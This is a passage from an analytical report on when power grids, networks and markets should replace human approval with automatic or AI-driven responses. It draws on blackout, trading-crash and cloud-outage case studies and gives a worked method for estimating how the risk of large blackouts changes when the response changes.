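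A stop button also works better for a robot arm, which is usually safe once halted, than for a grid controller. Halting a grid controller in the middle of an emergency leaves the emergency to operators who may not have been following it, and in the fast phase they couldn't press the button in time anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier find in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law concentrates on the companies that supply AI and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause people to over-rely on it. For example, a supplier's warning about bias does little to help a utility with one tired operator on a night shift.

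### Whether anyone checks

Regulators are only starting to find out how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, and to disclose their policies for it. Utility Dive reports that the commission is worried about invented answers, wrong settings, cyberattacks and growing dependence on AI.

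The New York utility Consolidated Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, maps and spotting equipment that may fail. The state's power authority analyses drone images of trees near its lines. None of these known uses controls the grid in real time. The order's definition of AI covers predictions, recommendations and decisions alike, so the inventories will be much more useful if companies also state who, if anyone, has to approve the result.

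Records of what the software did may be lacking too. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quotes an expert who says that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, so the "most" deserves little weight. The task force on the 2003 blackout could work out who knew what in Ohio because it had phone calls, logs and staff to interview. If the expert is even partly right, some utilities' AI systems leave no such trail, which would make a similar inquiry much harder.

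It would also make it hard to tell whether human approval means anything. Approval is a formality if the person almost never refuses, or has neither the time nor the information to refuse sensibly. The best evidence would be a log of how often operators reject the software's proposals and how long they spend on each, or a test in which someone deliberately inserts a bad proposal. No grid operator seems to have published either.

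The limited evidence comes mostly from computing. The clearest case is Rogers, where a faulty upgrade phase skipped senior approval because an algorithm had rated it low-risk. The December outage at AWS shows that one engineer's permissions can be enough to switch off a two-person check. Anthropic, the AI company, reported in early 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving actions to watching for ones to stop. This still requires attention, but it moves the agent one level up the scale.

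Grid emergencies offer weaker evidence. ERCOT's first order to shed load in February 2021 followed a fixed threshold, so the person who gave it was mostly applying a rule. The later orders took judgement, so it would be a mistake to automate the whole sequence just because the first step looked routine.

The table gives the usual level of each decision in late 2026. Individual companies differ, and the entries for AI agents are the least certain.

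| Decision | Present level | Human step removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting generator output every few seconds | Acts unless stopped | Adjusting generators by hand |
| Scheduling generators every few minutes | Acts unless stopped; review is largely a formality | Forecasting demand and choosing each plant's output |
| Reconnecting a line after a brief fault | Acts alone | Checking the line and closing the switch |
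| Checking whether the grid can survive another loss | Advises | Running the study, but not choosing the remedy |
| Isolating a fault on a local network | After approval or alone, depending on the utility | Finding the fault and planning the switching |
| Planned switching and emergency action on the main grid | Advises, at most | None |
| Ordering load shedding | Advises, at most; NERC's rules assume a person | None, apart from what relays do |
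| Rerouting phone and internet traffic | Acts alone | Choosing a new route |
| Removing cloud equipment that fails a health check | Acts alone | Confirming that the equipment is really broken |
| Rating the risk of a network change | Acted alone at Rogers in 2022 | Senior approval and a laboratory test |
| Diagnosing a cloud failure | Advises | Searching the logs |
| Repairing or changing live software with an AI agent | After approval by policy, alone where permissions allow | A second person's review |

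## Judge whether faster automatic response limits or enlarges failures

Software that acts without approval can respond in a fraction of a second, while the control rooms of 2003 needed many minutes. This speed helps if the response is right, but a wrong response may do most of its damage before anyone notices. There is good evidence of both outcomes, and which one a network gets depends on a few features of its design.

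### What a correct response can achieve

The case for automation is strongest in the fast phase, which moves too quickly for people to act. Software also isn't subject to night-shift fatigue or to the reluctance to cut off customers that the 2003 task force found among North American operators.

Since 2015, Ecuador has run a remedial action scheme for pairs of failures that could bring down its main transmission ring. The scheme disconnects preselected generators and customers in under 200 milliseconds, faster than control-room operators could act. Imai and colleagues report that it acted three times in its first year and prevented almost 3,000 megawatt-hours of unserved energy, worth about $4 million. They also report that low-frequency relays in Japan worked as designed after major earthquakes in 2011, 2021 and 2022. The Ecuadorian savings are an estimate of losses that didn't happen, and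 Imai and colleagues work for equipment makers and consultancies.

In *Optimal Control of Cascading Power Grid Failures* (2011), Bienstock used a model of the eastern US grid, with about 15,000 nodes and 23,000 lines, to test how much a computed response could save. The simulation removes some lines at random, favouring heavily loaded ones, and overloaded lines then fail in rounds, as in Spiewak and colleagues' model. Soon after the first failure, an algorithm computes a load-shedding rule for the rest of the cascade. The rule cuts supply to customers in any connected part of the grid where the worst overload passes a threshold, in proportion to the excess. Finding the rule took three to eight minutes for short cascades, so the method works only if the cascade starts slowly.

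The table shows the demand still served after four rounds.

| Lines removed | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 1% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 81% |
| 10 | 2% | 37% |
| 20 | 2% | 28% |
| 50 | 1% | 17% |

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. In the last round, the simulation forces every part of the grid to shed load until no line is overloaded. In a longer test with 20 rounds, the uncontrolled grid served 80 percent of demand after round 19, but the forced cut then reduced this to 2 percent. With the rule, the grid served 75 percent. But when Bienstock let the uncontrolled cascade continue, it stopped on its own in round 34 with 78 percent served, slightly more than with the rule.

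The rule did much better when line failures were partly random. Real lines may fail slightly below their limit or survive slightly above it. In 1,000 runs that allowed for this, the grid served 42 percent of demand on average with the rule and 8 percent without it. Lines stay overloaded for longer in an uncontrolled cascade, so they have more time to fail by chance.

The best rule in the 20-round test cut load only in rounds 2 and 7. Waiting often worked best in severe cascades, perhaps because many of the first lines to fail were unimportant, but waiting too long made the results worse. With random failures, rules that had to end the cascade by round 10 and by round 25 both averaged only 12 percent. A fast controller is therefore valuable partly because it allows a choice of when to act, while an operator who needs 10 minutes to decide may have only one chance. The simulation leaves out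 voltage and assumes that software can cut load anywhere.

### One bad sensor, three matching readings

An automatic controller can respond as designed to a false measurement. At 3:44 am on 11 January 2019, a bad connection in a voltage sensor at a Florida power plant made a steam turbine seem to produce much less power than it did. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) explains that the turbine's controller closed the steam valves because it treats such a mismatch as a sign that the turbine may spin too fast. Output fell and the mismatch disappeared, so the controller reopened the valves, which brought the mismatch back.

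This cycle repeated every four seconds for 18 minutes. Output swung by about 200 megawatts, and the swings spread as far as New England because the eastern grid naturally oscillates at a similar rate.

The plant's control system required two of its three power readings to agree, but all three depended on the same sensor. Suppose each reading is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the readings were independent, at least two would be wrong together about 0.03 percent of the time. With a shared sensor, they would be wrong together 1 percent of the time, about 34 times as often. Copies of one AI model that check each other's decisions could have the same weakness, since they may all misread the same situation.

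The Florida event ended when the plant's superintendent shut the turbine down without knowing why the valves were moving. People worried about automation want to keep this kind of human judgement. But ending the event took 18 minutes, and operators elsewhere didn't help. The hotline between reliability coordinators was out of order, so they phoned each other one at a time and passed on wrong information. As the swings faded, several balancing authorities were considering shutting down large generators, which could have caused a real shortage.

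NERC recommended considering another automatic device that would shut the turbine down if the alarm persists. Software can also help find the source, which the coordinators confirmed only hours later. ISO New England's *ISO-NE has developed a groundbreaking software solution* describes a program that has correctly traced several hundred such oscillations since 2017, though this is the grid operator's account of its own tool.

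### Controllers that undo each other's work

Separate controllers can each follow a sensible rule and still interfere with each other, as when one AWS program deleted the plan another had just installed. Grids have a similar problem with rooftop solar. If the homes on a local line are exporting solar power, a low-frequency relay that disconnects the line removes generation instead of demand, and frequency falls further. Imai and colleagues write that, for this reason, the Japanese grid company TEPCO plans to have a central system keep updating its relays' settings.

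Making every controller identical would avoid some of these conflicts, but then they could all make the same mistake. Testing different designs together is the obvious way to address conflicts between them, though the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

Companies may also use up the safety that automation provides. Statnett, the Norwegian grid operator, uses automatic schemes partly to send more power over existing lines, which brings in an estimated €25–50 million in revenue. The schemes can also postpone the need for new lines, and their false activations have been minor so far. But a grid that carries more power because a scheme will respond is in trouble if the scheme fails, much as Italy was in 2003 when nobody stopped the pumps in time. The same long-run effect appeared in OPA, with capable operators instead of software.

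### Operators out of practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the best-known objection to automation. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle emergencies, but without routine practice they lose the manual skills and knowledge of the process that emergencies require. People also lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a screen on which little happens. The automation may hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it's too large to control.

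Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that some came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A grid operator who has left the work to software may need just as long. In Italy in 2003, losing 15 minutes would have cut the time to act from 24 minutes to 9. At the invented stopping rate of 0.04 per minute, the chance of failing to stop the cascade would have risen from 38 to 70 percent.

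*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) suggests that better automation can leave staff less able to catch errors when it fails. The paper models organisations that check work with both software and trained staff. In its example, the organisation with the best software catches 99.3 percent of errors while the software works, compared with 86.8 percent for the one with the worst. But with the best software, practice no longer seems worthwhile, so when that software first fails, the staff catch only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent at the other organisation.

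If errors occurred at a steady rate and staff never relearned, the better software would still catch more errors overall unless it was unavailable more than 19 percent of the time. On a grid, though, software is more likely to fail during an emergency. MISO's monitoring tool failed in 2003 because its data didn't yet include line outages. Software can therefore perform well on average but very poorly in the cases that produce the largest blackouts.

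The best measurements of lost skill come from medicine, and they conflict. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients could explain some of the drop.

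*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 percent after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The margins of error in the two studies overlap, so a small loss of skill is consistent with both. Neither study tested a sudden takeover in an emergency, which is a harder task.

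Two other works argue that some people will never acquire the skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that users may not learn the basics they would need to take over. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that AI lets people supervise work outside their own field. Bainbridge had a similar worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand.

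Other industries require practice. Gan and Gan cite US rules under which a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty. Airline pilots must make three takeoffs and landings within 90 days. These rules measure practice, which is easier to check than the ability to handle a rare failure.

### Two market failures

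Financial markets offer the best-recorded case of machines making decisions that people used to make. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010) gives the timing at CME, the exchange Donohue ran, where investors trade futures on the S&P 500 share index. At 1:45:28 pm Chicago time, the futures price fell 12.75 points in half a second. Nearly half of that drop came in five milliseconds, from orders that sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each such sale lowers the price and can set off the next, as one overloaded power line can overload another.

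An automatic rule then halted trading for five seconds, while traders could still submit new orders. The price reopened slightly higher and rose nearly 4 percent in three minutes. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a fund's selling program had contributed to the crash and kept running for more than five minutes after the pause. Because that seller was still active, the pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return, though the price might have turned anyway, and Donohue was defending CME's own rule.

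Many individual shares kept falling. More than two minutes after the futures had turned, Accenture traded at one cent. Donohue argues that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share, orders moved to exchanges with no similar rule. That could explain the falls in Accenture and Procter & Gamble. But by his own timings, 3M reached its low almost five minutes before the exchange slowed trading in it, so rerouting can't explain that fall. The following month, US exchanges adopted a joint rule to pause trading in a share on all of them for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

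On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital had no working automatic shutoff. The US markets regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes how a technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth kept an old program that could no longer detect when an order was complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

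People were watching throughout, though nobody acted on 97 automatic emails about the error that morning. Senior staff saw an unusual position building up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and couldn't stop orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers trade wrongly too.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's positions grew to about $6.65 billion, at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at the limit could have ended the episode in about a second.

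### What carries over to physical networks

In both markets and power grids, a failure can reinforce itself faster than people can respond, and stopping one part can shift the problem to another. Share orders moved to other exchanges much as current moves to parallel lines. Knight's mistaken repair resembles one at Microsoft, where engineers put servers back into service and they froze again.

A complete trading halt is much harder to copy in other systems. An exchange can stop trading for five seconds with little harm and may be able to cancel bad trades later. Halting a grid's supply would itself be a blackout, and if a grid controller waits, overloaded lines keep heating. Buyers can also return to a market within seconds, whereas restoring damaged equipment takes longer. Computing networks are in between, because a company can freeze software updates for an hour but can't freeze its customers'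 traffic without causing an outage.

### Whether a pause has to be human

A pause can help by allowing time, for example, for a brief fault to clear, a second measurement to arrive or someone to recognise a mistake. Only the last of these needs a person. People's response times are also unpredictable. ETRANS took nine minutes to phone Italy in 2003, and FirstEnergy's operators never acted.

A designed delay has a known length, but engineers have to match it to the speed of the failure. In the invented grid example, failures in the fast phase double every 10 seconds, so they grow by 41 percent during a five-second delay and 64-fold during a one-minute delay. One length doesn't suit every case in markets either. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

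Limits on the size of any one action reduce the damage from a mistake without causing a delay, but they also restrict actions needed to prevent a collapse. On the night ERCOT nearly lost the Texas grid, it ordered 6,500 megawatts of cuts between 01:50 and 01:55, far more than a seemingly prudent limit of 1,000 megawatts every five minutes would have allowed.

Divided control areas can keep a mistake local. Suppose one controller runs a whole grid and has a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake during a storm. If four independent controllers each run part of the grid with the same chance of a mistake, the chance that at least one makes a serious mistake rises to 3.9 percent, but the chance that all four do falls to one in 100 million. The grid has more small failures but far fewer that cover all of it. This works only if the controllers are independent, and cascades can still cross the borders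 between areas, as they did in the Ohio and Italy blackouts.

| Safeguard | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | Judgement in unfamiliar situations | May come late or never |
| A designed delay | Time for checks and for brief faults to clear | The failure can grow in the meantime |
| A limit on each action | Less damage from one mistake | A smaller rescue |
| Divided control areas | Mistakes stay local | Slower coordination when a failure crosses borders |

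### When each case wins

The number of decisions matters as well as their quality. A controller that can act every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. Suppose it prevents one large blackout a year, and a wrong decision could cause one just as large. It does more good than harm only if it makes that mistake less than once in 105,000 decisions. If a size limit reduces the harm from each mistake to a hundredth, and the controller can still prevent the blackout, it can make mistakes 100 times as often before the harm outweighs the benefit. A relay that acts only when frequency falls below a set level has far fewer chances to go wrong.

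| Feature | Favours faster automatic response | Favours keeping a person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the failure | Seconds | Many minutes or hours |
| Type of failure | Engineers have listed or simulated it | New or ambiguous |
| Measurements | Independent of each other | Share a sensor or data source |
| Largest possible action | Small or easy to reverse | Affects the whole network |
| Other controllers | Tested together | May react to each other |
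| Spare capacity | The company keeps it | The company uses it to carry more |
| If the software fails | Relays or practised staff take over | No automatic backup, so people must stay in practice |

Low-frequency relays meet most of the conditions in the middle column, and so would automatic switching of Spain's reactors. An AI agent with permission to change an entire cloud service meets few of them, even if it's usually right. Bainbridge was stricter about failures that develop within seconds, arguing that nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

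Load shedding in the slow phase is the hardest decision to assign to either operators or software, because operators often have time to judge but may not use it. Software could prepare a cut and carry it out on its own only if operators have neither approved nor rejected it by a deadline. In Italy in 2003, a program with a 10-minute deadline could have stopped the pumps just in time. But operators who know the software will act have less reason to stay in practice, so the company would need regular drills in which the software doesn't act.

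## Recalculate the risk when the response changes

Whether a grid would have more or fewer large blackouts under software depends on how often its operators succeed now, how often the software would succeed, and how many failures it would cause. An analyst can combine these in seven steps:

1. Choose one measure of size and a threshold for a large event, such as 1,000 megawatts lost.
2. Mark each large event on record as slow or fast, according to whether operators had time to act.
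3. Count the near misses, here meaning slow cascades that people stopped before they became large.
4. Divide the near misses by all slow cascades, stopped or not, to get the operators' success rate.
5. Replace that rate with a range for the new response.
6. Add the large failures that the new system may cause.
7. Report the result as a range.

Suppose the record contains $F$ fast blackouts, $S$ slow ones and $M$ near misses. If the new response stops a share $p$ of slow cascades and causes $A$ large failures of its own, the expected number of large blackouts over the same period is

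$$N = F + (1-p)(S+M) + A.$$

This doesn't require a tail exponent, growth rates or stopping rates. It gives only the number of events above the threshold, not how far they exceed it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In 20 years, a grid has six large blackouts, four slow and two fast, and its operators stop 12 other slow cascades. They stop 12 of the 16 slow cascades, or 75 percent.

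| Response | Slow cascades that become large | Fast blackouts | Total in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, as recorded | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| None | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Automation that succeeds 95% of the time | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Automation that succeeds 50% of the time | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The two fast blackouts appear in every row because operators couldn't have affected them. If the software also acts in the fast phase, as automatic switching of Spain's reactors would, the calculation needs a separate success rate for those blackouts.

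At 95 percent, the software prevents 3.2 more large blackouts than the operators do. The gain disappears if it causes more than 3.2 new ones in 20 years, or about one every six years. If the analyst thinks it could cause anywhere from none to four, the range to report is 2.8 to 14 large blackouts, compared with six on record. That range applies to the first years after the change, before the grid's owners adjust its spare capacity to the new response.

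The power cuts operators make to prevent a collapse can themselves exceed the threshold for a large blackout, as they did in Texas in 2021. The event then counts as one large blackout whether or not operators act, so the calculation doesn't show any benefit from their action. The analyst can repeat the calculation with a threshold high enough to exclude the cuts but include the collapse they may have prevented.

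### Where the range for the software comes from

Experience on one grid can't establish a 95 percent success rate. To be 95 percent confident that the software stops at least 95 percent of slow cascades, a company would have to see it stop 59 in a row. At a rate of 16 slow cascades every 20 years, seeing 59 would take about 74 years.

The evidence therefore has to come mostly from simulated cascades, which may be easier to stop than real ones. Software may also fail for the same reasons operators did, such as missing data. If the software stopped the same 12 cascades and missed the same four, the total would stay at six, however well it did in simulations.

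New failures are just as hard to rule out. If the software ran for five years without causing a large blackout, the true rate could still be as high as 12 blackouts in 20 years, at the same level of confidence. The company would need almost 19 years without one to show that the rate is below 3.2 in 20 years. Ten grids running the same software could provide that much experience in about two years, but only if their failures were independent. A shared bug could stay hidden on all ten, as one did on Microsoft's email servers.

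### Missing and doubtful near misses

The near-miss total is the least reliable of the counts. Suppose operators stopped 36 slow cascades but the analyst found only 12 of them. Correcting the count raises the number of blackouts without any response from 18 to 42. It also raises the operators' success rate from 75 to 90 percent, which makes the software look less attractive.

The opposite error is to count events that wouldn't have become large anyway, and often nobody can tell which events these are. Winter Storm Fern, which Robb called a near miss, may be one.

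One solution is to give each near miss a probability of becoming a blackout instead of counting it as a whole one. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, does something similar for reactors. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, NRC staff screen every event report that plants must file. For an event such as a lost power supply, they take what failed as given and calculate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged. For equipment that was out of order, they calculate how much that probability rose while it was unavailable. An event usually counts as a precursor, the programme's term for a near miss, if the result is at least one in a million.

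According to Hunter (2025), *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, the NRC received 165 reports in 2024, analysed 24 and identified 10 precursors, one of which had no report. Over 10 years it identified 74 precursors, two of which accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. Both began when a plant lost its outside power supply.

A simple count would treat those two like the other 72. It would also depend on the threshold, which varies by plant for some events. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana had a probability of six in a million and didn't count, while a power loss at South Texas counted with a probability of four in a million.

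In the invented grid, suppose that without operators, six of the 12 near misses would each have had a 90 percent chance of becoming a large blackout, four a 50 percent chance and two a 10 percent chance. The expected number of large blackouts from these near misses would then be 7.6.

| | 12 near misses | 36 near misses | 12 near misses, weighted to 7.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' success rate | 75% | 90% | 66% |
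| Large blackouts with no response | 18 | 42 | 13.6 |
| With automation at 95% | 2.8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| With automation at 50% | 10 | 22 | 7.8 |
| New failures that cancel the gain at 95% | 3.2 | 2 | 3.4 |

The forecast for very good software hardly depends on the number of near misses, but the forecasts for no response and for mediocre software depend on it heavily. An analyst with a poor list of near misses can therefore make a more reliable forecast for software that almost always works than for software that fails half the time.

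### Confidence intervals for a handful of events

Even a perfect 20-year record is a small sample. If large blackouts occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and standard formulas give the range of long-run averages that fit the count. But blackout rates drift and events cluster somewhat, so the true uncertainty is larger than this range.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
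|---|---|---|
| Large blackouts in 20 years | 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 |
| Fast blackouts | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| Large blackouts with no response | 18 | 10.7 to 28.4 |
| Operators' success rate | 75% | 48% to 93% |

The success rate is a better guide to the operators' effect than the intervals for six and 18. The overlap between those intervals doesn't mean that operators might have no effect. The 18 includes the same six blackouts, so the two numbers tend to be too high or too low together. If the success rate is between 48 and 93 percent, slow blackouts would become between 1.9 and 14 times as frequent without operators.

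Two of the 2.8 blackouts forecast for the better software are fast ones, and their long-run average could be anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2. This uncertainty doesn't affect the saving of 3.2 blackouts, because the fast blackouts cancel out of the comparison. But the saving is estimated from only four slow blackouts, and allowing for chance in that number alone, it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 9.1.

Smaller events can narrow the estimates. In *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data*, Zhou, Dobson and colleagues (2020) point out that outage history alone can't be used to test a proposed improvement. They therefore built a model from the 6,687 cascades that Dobson and colleagues had studied earlier. In the model, the chance of each wave of line outages depends on which lines failed in the previous wave. A researcher can change those chances and recalculate the cascade sizes.

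Many combinations of lines occur only once or twice in the data. If a combination occurred once and the cascade continued, the raw estimate of the chance of stopping there is zero. Zhou and colleagues pull such estimates towards the average for all combinations, which raises this one to about 36 percent. To measure the uncertainty, they resampled the recorded cascades 500 times and rebuilt the model each time. Cascades with 10 or more waves made up 0.22 percent of the total, or about 15 cascades, and the margin of error was a factor of 1.44 either way.

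They then reduced the chance of failure by 80 percent for the 10 lines most involved in large cascades, which made large cascades 45 percent less likely. Doing the same for 10 random lines made large cascades only 11 percent less likely. An analyst could instead represent a new response by changing the chances that a cascade stops, but would still need a record of what operators did to know how much to change them.

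In the same data, a cascade's chance of stopping was 87 percent after the first wave but only 22 to 30 percent after the fifth to ninth, so one success rate is unlikely to fit every slow cascade. If there are enough events, the analyst should estimate the operators' success separately for early and late interventions.

### Competing-risks analysis

Statisticians use competing-risks analysis when one outcome prevents them from seeing another. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, traces it to Bernoulli's attempt in 1760 to separate the risk of dying from smallpox from other causes of death. In a slow cascade, the competing outcomes are entering the fast phase and being stopped by an operator. Each would happen at some time if the other didn't come first, but the analyst sees only the earlier one. The analysis can replace time with any quantity that never decreases, such as the number of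 lines lost.

When an operator acts probably depends on how soon the cascade would have entered the fast phase, although the usual assumption is that the two times are independent. In Lindqvist's example, independence is clearly unreasonable because maintenance crews service a machine when they see signs that it's about to break. Operators likewise act on the cases that look worst, so the cascades they stop are probably more dangerous than the ones they leave alone.

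The assumption can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the invented grid also had 16 slow cascades that operators left alone and that died out. Four of the 20 slow cascades that operators didn't stop then became large, or one in five. If the 12 they did stop were no more dangerous than these, we would expect 2.4 of them to have become large without operators, for a total of 8.4 large cascades. If operators correctly picked out the dangerous ones, all 12 would have become large, and the total would be 18.

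More data of the same kind can't settle the question. Lindqvist cites a proof by Tsiatis that for any model in which the times are related, a model with independent times fits the observations equally well. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* notes that researchers can estimate how often one outcome occurs while the other is also possible, but they can't infer from this what would happen if they removed the other.

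The data do, however, limit the possible rate at which dangerous cascades would enter the fast phase without operators. Suppose the 16 dangerous cascades lasted 15 minutes on average before they entered the fast phase or ended, a total of four hours. Four entered the fast phase, a rate of one per hour, and operators stopped 12, a rate of three per hour. If these rates are constant and the rate without operators would be too, a result that Lindqvist describes puts the rate without operators between one and four per hour. Assuming independence gives one per hour, the most optimistic value in that range.

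The rate at which cascades enter the fast phase matters if the replacement responds more slowly than the operators. Suppose it needs 20 minutes. At a rate of one per hour, 28 percent of the 16 cascades, or about 4.5, would enter the fast phase before it could act. At close to four per hour, 74 percent would, or almost 12.

An analyst can get a single answer by making a different assumption, called "random signs censoring", though the same data can't test it either. Under this assumption, whether the crew acts in time doesn't depend on when the machine would have failed, so the four cascades that operators missed would be a fair sample of all 16. On a grid, operators are probably more likely to miss the fastest cascades, so this method would tend to make slow cascades look faster than they are.

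A better solution is to record the circumstances of each outage. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) proves that, under certain conditions, such data can make it possible to separate the risks. For example, if the number of operators on duty varied for reasons unrelated to the state of the grid, an analyst could compare how similar cascades ended with more and fewer operators.

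### What operators should record

The calculation would be much easier if control rooms kept a record of every intervention, including those after which nothing happened. It should contain:

- **The times.** When the danger first showed in the data, when someone noticed it, when they acted and when the action took effect.
- **Who or what acted.** An operator, a relay or other software, and whether a person approved the software's action, changed it or rejected it.
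- **The estimated size without the action.** A range and a probability are better than one figure.
- **The state of the grid.** Load, equipment out of service, weather, staff on duty and the automatic backup available.
- **Cases left alone.** Similar warnings on which nobody acted, and how they ended.

The estimated outage size is the hardest to get right. The control room should save the state of the grid just before the action, so that engineers can later run many simulations without that action. The people who gave the order should not run these simulations.

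No organisation seems to collect all of this for power grids. NERC comes closest, but its figures are in separate lists. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts the hours in which operators shed load: 70.5 in 2021, 56.5 in 2022, none in 2023 and 0.43 in 2024. It doesn't estimate what would have happened without the load shedding.

NERC also counted 21 energy alerts at the highest level in 2024. Operators shed load during only one. Nine of the alerts came from an area whose procedures require such an alert before it can ask its neighbours for help. Treating every alert as a near miss would therefore greatly exaggerate how often operators prevented an outage.

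Utilities report the correct operations of protective relays as well as the mistakes, so analysts can calculate an error rate. In 2024, relay protection operated 19,370 times, 1,085 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 5.6 percent. NERC seems to publish no such count for operators' decisions.

Its closest substitute is a count of how often, and for how long, power flows or other measurements exceed limits meant to prevent cascades. On the eastern and Quebec grids, one such breach lasted more than 10 minutes in 2024, down from a peak of 38 such breaches in 2019. But part of that peak came from better record-keeping. One company had found that its operators couldn't always tell when they had breached a limit, and its reported breaches rose sharply after it installed software to identify them automatically. An analyst using the earlier figures would have missed many dangerous situations that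 operators needed to correct.
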